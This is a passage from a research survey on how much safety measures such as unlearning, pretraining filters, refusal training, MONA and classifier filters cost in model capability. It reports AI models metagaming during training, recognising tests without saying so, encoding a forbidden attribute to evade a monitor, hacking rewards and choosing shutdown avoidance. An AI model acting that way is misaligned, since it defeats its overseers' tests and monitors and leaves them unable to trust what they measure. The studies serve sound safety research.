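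Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to separate two subjects than this one-dimensional example does. But the researchers still encountered a version of the problem. They had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but found that RMU worked better with unrelated text, because training on text close to the forget set restored the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

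### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The table gives results from *The WMDP Benchmark* for three open models before and after RMU removed hazardous knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity. Every row except the last shows percentage scores on tests where guessing would score 25%. The last row shows scores on a conversation test graded by GPT-4.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
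| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
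| Conversation | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The MMLU average fell by only 1 or 2 points, but two of the three models ended up scoring about as well as guessing in virology, and all three lost at least 20 points in computer security. The researchers wanted the models to keep their introductory knowledge of both subjects. These losses barely change the average because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower its average by 0.8 points.

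Fluency needs to be tested separately, because a model can lose it and still answer multiple-choice questions fairly well. An older method called SCRUB lowered Zephyr's MMLU score only moderately, to 51.2%, but its conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, leaving it barely able to hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using a later method, TAR, partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged abilities it wasn't aimed at.

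Newer variants of RMU are designed to be more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that disturbs only the features that matter most for the forget set. In tests on two small models, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and slightly higher MMLU accuracy. RMU already lowered the MMLU average very little, so a slight gain in that average doesn't show how the newer method affects accuracy on virology.

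Rinberg and colleagues built a test for the ground between the forget set and a general exam. They extracted 584 topics from the hazardous biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and had a language model write five questions about each article. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other kinds of influenza. Those around rank 400 cover general matters such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond rank 500 are unrelated. The ripple effect at distance x is then

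R(x) = average, over topics at distance x, of (accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal).

Eight removal methods tested on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, all did the most damage on topics close to the target. With most of them, accuracy recovered on more distant topics, but TAR and gradient difference caused steep losses even there. Earlier work had scored the same methods on MMLU and reported minimal loss. ELM produced nearly the same curve of accuracy against distance on four base models, so a developer could perhaps forecast a method's damage to other topics by trying it on a small open model first.

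The sizes of these effects are less certain than their ranking. The correct answer was B or C in 82% of the questions and A in 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance cancels out because both versions of a model are tested on the same questions. That holds only if the removal doesn't change which letter the model tends to choose when guessing. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, while one with equally little knowledge that always chose A would score 10%.

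There is now fairly direct evidence that shared representations are one cause of the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of training steps. The more masking a model had, the less its representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. They then applied the same three removal methods to all six models, without deleting the parameters reserved for biology.

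With RMU and one other removal method, for the same rise in loss on biology, performance on retained subjects fell about a quarter as much in the models with the least overlap as in the ordinary model. With the third method, it fell about three-quarters as much, and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues point out that masking may change other things about a model too, so overlap can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, though the data and removal methods were the same throughout. A developer who expects to remove a subject later could reduce the damage by keeping that subject separate from the start.

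### Removing a subject compared with never teaching it

*DETER* allows a comparison between filtering and later removal at the same model size. It filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then applied RMU to the filtered model. It measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers to exam questions, relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

At a billion parameters, filtering alone raised this loss by 1.27 in medicine and by 0.44 in biology, the closest subject meant to be kept. Adding RMU brought the increases to 4.69 and 1.13, so it more than doubled the damage to biology but increased the damage to medicine by an even larger factor. The ratio of biology's increase to medicine's fell from 0.35 with filtering alone to 0.24 with RMU added, and it was also lower with RMU at the three smaller sizes.

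That ratio probably makes RMU look better than it is. Scrambling activations can make a model worse at a subject than a model that never studied it, and the extra loss doesn't reflect any further removal of knowledge. For this reason, Wybitul and colleagues stopped their removals soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology. *DETER*'s method, which suppresses medicine during pretraining, is a fairer comparison because it also pushes the model away from the subject. At a billion parameters, it raised the loss by 4.09 in medicine and 0.59 in biology. That is nearly the same effect on medicine as RMU's, with about half the damage to biology. At the smallest model size, the two methods damaged biology about equally.

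Image generators show a larger gap. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could draw the 131 kinds of dog in a standard 1,000-class image collection but not the other 869 classes. Their method trains on all the images but steers the identity of restricted objects into a separate branch of the network, which the developer detaches before use. They compared it with several methods that act on a finished model. The best of these was UCE, which edits the weights. In the table, "prompt match" scores how well a picture of a dog fits its whole description, and FID measures how far the pictures are from real ones, so a lower FID is better.

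| Model | Prompt match | FID | Draws the right dog | Draws a restricted class on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on everything | 0.68 | 7.92 | 82% | 67% |
| Trained on dogs only | 0.48 | 10.72 | 80% | 2% |
| Restricted branch detached | 0.63 | 8.35 | 81% | 0% |
| Edited afterwards with UCE | 0.31 | 12.43 | 79% | 7% |

Editing cut the prompt match by 0.37, compared with 0.20 for training without the restricted images and 0.05 for isolating them in a branch. The edited model still drew the right breed almost as often as the other models did, so most of the damage must have been elsewhere in the picture, such as in the setting or the pose. Removing 87% of all classes is extreme, and removing only a handful should do less harm.

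Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tried late removal under ideal conditions. They took a finished model with a different architecture, added the detachable branches and retrained it on all the original data. With the restricted branch detached, it drew the right dog 86% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that had the branches from the start and 83% for the unrestricted model. Late removal therefore need not ruin the skills a developer wants to keep. Much of UCE's damage probably came from making an edit that took little computation and didn't go back to the training data. Full retraining takes much more computation, so it loses the advantage that made later removal attractive.

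Some methods produce a similar effect without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations as it runs. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU from 58.9% to just over 58%. RMU achieved about the same suppression on that model and lowered MMLU by 1.0 point, although it was also removing hazardous biology knowledge. These results suggest that general performance falls because the methods disturb activations that several skills share, and that it matters little whether the change is stored in the weights or applied at run time. Here too, accuracy on computer security could have fallen more than the MMLU average shows.

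Run-time methods do not always do less damage to a model's other capabilities. In the dog experiment, the run-time method SAFREE reduced the share of correctly drawn dogs from 82% to 73%, a larger drop than UCE caused, and the model still drew restricted classes 28% of the time.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Most developers train a model to refuse to use dangerous knowledge rather than trying to remove that knowledge. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also make the model less capable, an effect called the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of this effect to Askell and colleagues in 2021, who examined whether aligned models were weaker than raw ones.

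*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. This training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies the team tested, merging the weights of different versions of the model worked best, but a slight loss remained.

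Those results are mostly of historical interest, since they come from models that answered immediately. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought first, have more capability to lose. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions. One version of the data paired each question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, included a long chain of thought before each answer. Training on the first version took ten minutes on eight high-end chips.

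| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals lowered average accuracy across three tests by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points. The larger drop is clear, because accuracy on 500 mathematics problems alone fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. The smaller drop is less certain, because 3.3 of the 7.1 points come from the model solving three fewer problems in a 30-problem competition.

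Huang and colleagues call the loss a tax and think the trade-off may be unavoidable with this order of training. Their results for two other models don't fit that description well. After training on SafeChain, a model called LIMO scored 8.1 points lower on a science test but was no safer, with its share of harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1.0 point, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar-looking text does less damage.

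If this explanation is right, much of the loss comes from the style of the fine-tuning data and has little to do with safety. Fine-tuning the same models on harmless questions with equally short, fixed thoughts would test this. If reasoning fell just as far, the refusals would not be the cause.

Later work tries to eliminate the loss. Some researchers write safety examples that contain better reasoning, and others freeze the parameters that reasoning depends on most. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and finishes with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, unless the problem with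 their short refusals was that they all contained the same thought.

Better data appears to remove most of the loss. Replacing short refusals with SafeChain cut the loss by three-quarters, though it also halved the reduction in harmful answers. Training again on ordinary data should also help, as it did for the image generator that Sundara Rajan and colleagues retrained. A careful developer should therefore lose much less than the 31 points lost to careless safety training.

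### Hidden skills and missing ones

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues quote 2023 work by Jain and colleagues (not the Jain at Cursor), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed.

Whether RMU appears to remove knowledge or hide it depends on the test. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports two tests that suggest removal. In the first, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. The second was a search for nonsense strings that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the treated one.

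Other evidence suggests that the models still had the knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues found that removal methods hurt accuracy on the benchmark's own questions far more than on closely related ones, which may mean that the models had lost particular phrasings but kept the ideas. Retraining provides stronger evidence. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, biology knowledge returned after 50 steps of retraining in a model treated with RMU, compared with 350 in one trained under the strict filter. RMU's inventors suspected that, because the method edits three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than erase it.

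The measurements don't show that hiding a skill does less damage than destroying it, even though the underlying machinery survives. RMU seems mostly to hide hazardous biology, yet it reduced virology scores to the level of guessing. Short refusals leave dangerous knowledge in place, but they halved one model's reasoning score. Ordinary users can't retrain the model, so they lose the hidden skill and any neighbouring skill that disappeared with it, just as if both had been destroyed.

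A company that keeps its weights private can limit this loss by offering two versions of the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes serving the treated version to the public and the original to approved users, such as biosecurity researchers. Approved virologists could then still use the model's knowledge of virology, and the removal would affect only people without access to the original.

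## Training models to lack self-knowledge or long-range planning

Most of the removal experiments so far concern subjects such as biology, where a developer can collect texts to leave out or suppress. No comparable collection exists for recognising a test, planning ahead or using notes. Whether training can easily weaken these abilities depends partly on how models acquire them.

### How reasoning about tests grows in training

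In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced this for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They studied a stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. This stretch aimed only at capability and came before any safety training.

Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the task. In one impossible coding task, for example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. In alignment tests, the share of o3's answers that mentioned the possibility of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, which included no alignment scenarios. In capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. It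 also rose during the training of more recent OpenAI models.

In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In a question-and-answer test that o3 knew was an evaluation, it reasoned more about being evaluated as training progressed when a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

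Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming helps models earn reward in many settings. If so, training for capability would keep bringing metagaming back after a developer removed it. But the study did not include a second o3 trained without metagaming, so the results show that metagaming grew alongside capability but do not establish that capability depends on it.

Earning reward is also different from being useful. A programmer who asks what a reviewer will check often writes better code, and a model that stopped doing this would be less useful. By the end of training, o3 was also searching its environment for a grading program it assumed was there, and users would lose nothing if it stopped. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, so removing visible metagaming would change few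 ordinary answers.

### Silence and ignorance

Later training, including safety training, affected o3's metagaming unevenly. Between the end of the capability phase and release, the share of answers containing it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario and from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the question-and-answer test. The fall in the log scenario could mean that o3 had stopped thinking about oversight or that it had stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which, and they warn that training directly against the written reasoning may only make a model better at avoiding detection.

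How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor guide to how often it recognizes a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

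The same paper describes a model trained to recognise tests without saying so. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it on examples of reasoning from which another model had deleted every mention of tests and of the sign.

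The researchers told the finished model that it belonged to this family and gave it the MMLU exam. In 17% of sampled answers it remarked that the question looked like a test, compared with 34.5% for the original model, but it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers. When the instructions also said it was not being evaluated, it used the sign in only 0.1%, so the sign depended on the idea of evaluation as well as the format of the questions. The experiment shows that a model can mostly stop talking about tests and still act on recognising them. However, because the training also rewarded the model for marking tests, the experiment doesn't show what training a model only to stay silent about them would do.

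The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using three families of methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method had a median score of 0.72 across four benchmarks. A developer who trained a model to be unaware of tests would therefore have trouble confirming that the training had worked, and any cost they measured might be only the cost of training the model not to mention tests.

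For silence there are at least some scores. The table compares the original model with the trained one, both without added instructions.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Median tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 91.5% | 89.0% | 875 → 408 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 95.2% | 92.9% | 2,445 → 525 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 85.9% | 81.0% | 870 → 358 |
| IFEval (following instructions exactly) | 90.6% | 85.2% | 3,356 → 816 |

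The losses of 2.3 to 5.4 points are too large to be sampling error, but learning not to mention tests may not have caused them. Deleting passages made the preferred examples shorter, and the model learned to reason much more briefly about everything. The invented documents may also have lowered the scores. The researchers set a lower maximum answer length for the trained model, but that probably mattered little, since at least 95% of its answers on each of these tests were well below the maximum. A fair control would be a model trained on equally short reasoning that still mentioned tests. Huang and colleagues' experiment with short refusals left the same question open.

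### Changing awareness at run time

The researchers also steered the trained model towards behaving as if it were in ordinary use. They wrote sixteen pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a steering direction. They added this direction at six layers while the model answered 500 general-knowledge questions. Strength in the table is the size of the addition as a percentage of the typical activation size.

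| Strength | Answers with the sign | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.1% | – |
| 8% | 82.8% | +0.8 |
| 10% | 69.0% | −1.2 |
| 12% | 46.6% | −0.2 |
| 13% | 40.0% | −4.0 |
| 14% | 29.6% | −7.4 |

At a strength of 12%, steering roughly halved the use of the sign and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The true loss is probably a little larger. The researchers chose the setting by its results on these questions, the standard error is about 2 points, and steering at slightly earlier or later layers with the same strength lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 4.8 points. Beyond 12%, the loss grew quickly. Steering also had less effect where the cues were stronger, and at the chosen setting the model still marked 90.6% of its MMLU answers.

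Telling the model in a single sentence that it was not being evaluated worked better. With that sentence, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset, and scores on the four capability tests stayed within half a point of those without it. Telling the model that a business customer was using it had much less effect, perhaps because a company can evaluate a model that is already in use.

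These run-time methods took fewer resources than the training that silenced the model, but none of them clearly removed knowledge. Steering and the added sentence changed how often the model used a sign it had learned to associate with evaluations. The model may still have been able to recognise a test, and a more capable model might not treat the sentence as true. The results also may not carry over to other models. The paper cites earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size, and even the direction, of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models.

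### Leaving out text about AI

A developer could instead try to stop a model from learning about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* compares two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. The filter removed documents that matched lists of terms, including unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents.

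Filtering made the model less likely to choose misaligned actions. The researchers described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. On questions based on articles and podcasts, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On questions based on textbooks, the rates were 22% and 40%.

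After the same assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests and the unfiltered model averaged 0.49. Calculated from the individual test scores, the gap is about 0.014, and half of it comes from a test of handling individual letters. Knowing less about AI seems unlikely to make a model worse at spelling, and the researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

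This matched training run tests the effect of text about AI, but not quite the effect of self-knowledge. The filter deliberately kept basic facts about AI, and the prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant, so a model could lose its pessimistic expectations about AI and still know what it was. The main experiments measured which action the model chose, not whether it understood its own situation or could recognise a test.

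Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, at about 1% of the training data, changed the model's choices more than filtering did. It cut misaligned choices on the first set of questions to 9%, but it also lowered the average on general tests by 2 to 4 points, a larger drop than filtering caused. A developer who cares only about how a model behaves, not what it knows, may therefore prefer to add such documents rather than filter.

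### Rewarding each step by how it looks in advance

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, limits planning through the training objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value an action by

reward now + expected reward from all later steps.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove:

reward now + overseer's approval.

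The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training gives it no reason to learn a plan whose steps don't look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on made-up loan applications, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent then saw only the rewritten text and accepted or rejected the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

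With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone. When it rewrote the application of a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year, it described her debts as very low relative to her income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that the margin was extremely thin. Neither version mentioned nationality, so the monitor had nothing to penalise.

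MONA prevents the agent from learning to write coded summaries by removing the reward for them. Suppose a neutral summary leads to the correct decision 70% of the time, a coded one always does, and a correct decision has a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the summary with the reward from the next step, so the coded version receives 0.3 more on average. MONA trains the summary only on the monitor's penalty, which is zero for both versions, so the agent has no reason to learn the code.

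The results matched this reasoning in all five runs. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the ordinary agent did better. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities and kept everything else the same, including the correct decisions, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change.

### What MONA gives up

On the loan task, MONA reduced measured accuracy by as much as 30 points, but all of the lost accuracy depended on information that the developer had forbidden, so by the developer's own standard there was no loss. In another experiment, the agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced easy tests and poor programs. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate tests of what the user had asked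 for.

Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to reward cheating, so most of the reward lost under MONA came from cheating. Where the reward accurately measures performance, losing it would mean performing worse. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

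The MONA paper also proves that the method loses no performance if the overseer's approval is perfect. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do from the next step onwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The loss therefore depends on the gap between the best plan available and the best plan the overseer can recognise. This gap may be small for routine office work and large for tasks at which AI already outperforms people. The language-model experiments had only two steps per task and rewards that the agent could exploit, so they don't measure the loss on long tasks whose rewards can't be exploited.

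The cheating can return if a developer tries to narrow the gap by basing approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the agent again learned to encode nationality.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested approval from an imperfect overseer in the third of the original environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent can cheat by blocking a camera with another box and then scoring twice. In the original team's results, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while a MONA agent with perfect approval did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

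The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is not a fair estimate of how much imperfect approval reduces performance. That agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't informative either.

MONA might not reduce metagaming. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action. It may therefore still learn to think about what the overseer wants to see, even though it has no incentive to set up a trick that would earn it reward later.

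### Shortening a model's horizon by training

MONA limits which long plans an agent learns, but it doesn't remove the agent's ability to work on long tasks. That ability is hard to remove without also making the model worse at short tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell as tasks got longer, and small improvements on a single step let models complete much longer tasks.

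Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p and that any failure ruins the task. The length at which an agent succeeds half the time is then

H = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

At 99% accuracy per step, H, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is 69 steps. At 98% it is 34. To reduce H to 7 steps, training would have to lower accuracy per step from 99% to about 90.6%, which would cut success on five-step tasks from 95% to 61%. Capping the running system at seven steps would leave success on those tasks at 95%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

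The same paper found that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes once its earlier output contains some, which affects long tasks more than short ones. Training could perhaps strengthen this tendency and shorten the horizon without much harm to performance on short tasks. But few developers would want to release an agent that gets worse after its first error.

An experiment in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a restricted horizon in training. The researchers trained agents to use simulated websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. Agents trained with longer limits did better on sites that required exploration, such as a content-management system, but the limit made little difference on a simpler forum site resembling Reddit.

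The agent with the 5-step limit learned quickly at first and then got worse with further training. The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of data, because the agents learned from their successful attempts, and short attempts succeed less often and contain fewer steps. Some of the loss may therefore come from too few examples rather than too little practice at long tasks. Giving every agent the same amount of successful experience would help separate these causes. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of withholding extra practice from a model that had already learned a good deal about planning in pretraining.

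### Training a model to use memory less

None of the studies described so far trained a model to use its memory less, so they don't directly measure how much that would reduce performance. The closest evidence comes from models trained to use memory more, such as *AutoMem*'s model for managing notes.

Researchers could measure the effect of this kind of training by comparing two matched copies of a model, one of which is rewarded for ignoring stored notes. Suppose the unrestricted copy scores 60 with notes and 50 without, and the restricted copy scores 49 and 48. Training would have cut the benefit of notes from 10 points to 1, and the 2-point drop without notes would be spillover. A user with notes would lose 11 points in total, compared with 10 if the unrestricted model's memory were switched off.

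The tests should also include ordinary file work, where spillover seems most likely because the agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* used the same commands for files and notes.

### How far results on factual subjects carry over

Some self-knowledge consists of facts that a classifier could find in text, as Rathi and Radford's classifier did for medicine. These facts include which company made a model, what the well-known benchmarks contain and how developers monitor written reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed discussions of monitoring. For facts like these, the small losses in the filtering experiments are a reasonable guide to the losses to expect.

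A model can recognise a test from its form, such as four lettered options, without having read about AI safety. The model that marked tests with a section sign did so in nearly all its answers to multiple-choice exams but in only 2.8% of its answers on the instruction-following test. Removing exams from the training data might weaken this recognition, but it would also make a model's abilities harder to measure. *Alignment Pretraining* instead added about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that its models would be familiar with the format.

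Planning and the use of notes are even harder to isolate, because a model would still learn them from the data left after filtering, just as Marosi and Antal's model partly learned the skill they withheld from the rest of chess. The losses measured on factual subjects are probably closer to a lower bound on the losses from removing these abilities than to a prediction of them.

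## What released models show about filters and omitted training

Most of the training experiments described so far used models much smaller than the ones companies sell. In 2026 Anthropic used both methods to restrict its commercial models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. It released one model to the public with filters and to selected partners without them, and it tried to limit what other models learned about cyberattacks in training. Anthropic has published direct comparisons for the filters but apparently none for the training limits.

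### One model with and without filters

Anthropic (2026) released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June as two configurations of the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safety classifiers that screen for four kinds of request: those involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier language models.

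Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the company's next most capable public model, and show the user a notice. Software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on the fallback. The cyber classifier, which Anthropic later also used on Claude Opus 5, works in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the request.

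The system card for the pair gives scores for both configurations on four benchmarks. Two are versions of SWE-bench, which consists of real software engineering tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model operates a computer, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 command-line tasks. Fable's scores include the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 (no filters) | Fable 5 (filters) | Opus 4.8 (fallback) | Cost of filters (points) |
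| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 |

The filters lowered scores on ordinary programming and computer use by half a point or less, which could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos and so lost 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.8, even though a filter triggered in only 20.9% of trials. After a filter triggered, Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Some of the 3.7-point drop may be chance, because the difference has a standard error of up to 2.3 points with 445 trials per configuration.

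The Opus 5 card, published in July, gives Fable's scores on more benchmarks. Comparing them with Mythos's scores from June suggests losses of 0.6 points on BrowseComp, 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions from many subjects) without tools, and 5.6 points on a version of SWE-bench that covers nine programming languages. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic may have changed its set-up between the two cards. The set-up probably stayed the same for the first two tests, because both cards give the same scores for Opus 4.8 on them.

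### Estimating the loss on FrontierBench

The Opus 5 card reports that on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks, Fable's classifiers flagged 42% of calls to the model, in 26% of trials. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls, in 4% of trials. Flagged calls went to Opus 4.8 in both cases. The card gives no Mythos score for FrontierBench.

These figures limit how much the filters can have cost. If they affected a share r of the trials, then

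loss = r × (success on those trials without filters − success on them with filters).

The difference in brackets can't exceed 100 points, so Fable lost at most 26 points. It would have lost that much only if it solved every affected task without filters and none with them.

A more realistic estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that the affected trials succeeded 18.7% of the time, which was Opus 4.8's average on the whole benchmark. Fable averaged 33.7% overall, so its unaffected trials must have averaged

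(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 ≈ 39.0%.

The second assumption is that, without filters, the affected trials would have done as well as the rest. The loss is then 0.26 × (39.0 − 18.7), or about 5.3 points. The most it could be under this assumption is 11.8 points, if every affected trial had failed. For Opus 5, which averaged 44.4%, the same method gives a loss of about 1.1 points.

A loss of 5 points is enough to change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that never triggered a filter on these tasks, scored 37.5%, which is above Fable's measured score but below the 39.0% estimated for Fable without filters. The filters might also explain about half of Opus 5's 10.7-point lead over Fable. That lead is otherwise surprising, because Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable than Fable overall.

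Both assumptions could be wrong. FrontierBench includes computational biology, and tasks that trigger a biology filter may be easier or harder than average for either model. The affected trials also seem to have been long. If the 42% refers to all calls in the test, 26% of the trials contained at least 42% of the calls, which makes them at least 1.6 times as long as the average trial. Long tasks tend to be hard, so Fable might have failed many of them anyway, in which case the loss would be smaller than 5 points. Opus 4.8 also took over work that Fable had begun, and it may have benefited from a good start or struggled to continue another model's plan.

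The method can be tested on Terminal-Bench because Mythos's score there is known. It predicts a loss of 0.4 points from Fable's and Opus 4.8's scores alone, and only 1.1 points when Mythos's actual average is used for the unfiltered model. The measured loss was 3.7 points. If the unaffected trials matched Mythos's average, the affected ones succeeded about 70% of the time, well below Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%. Either the filters triggered on tasks that were hard for Opus 4.8, or the handover lowered the success rate, or chance produced much of the difference.

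A second check is more favourable to the first assumption. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable outcomes. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks on its own, so it did no worse than usual on the diverted tasks.

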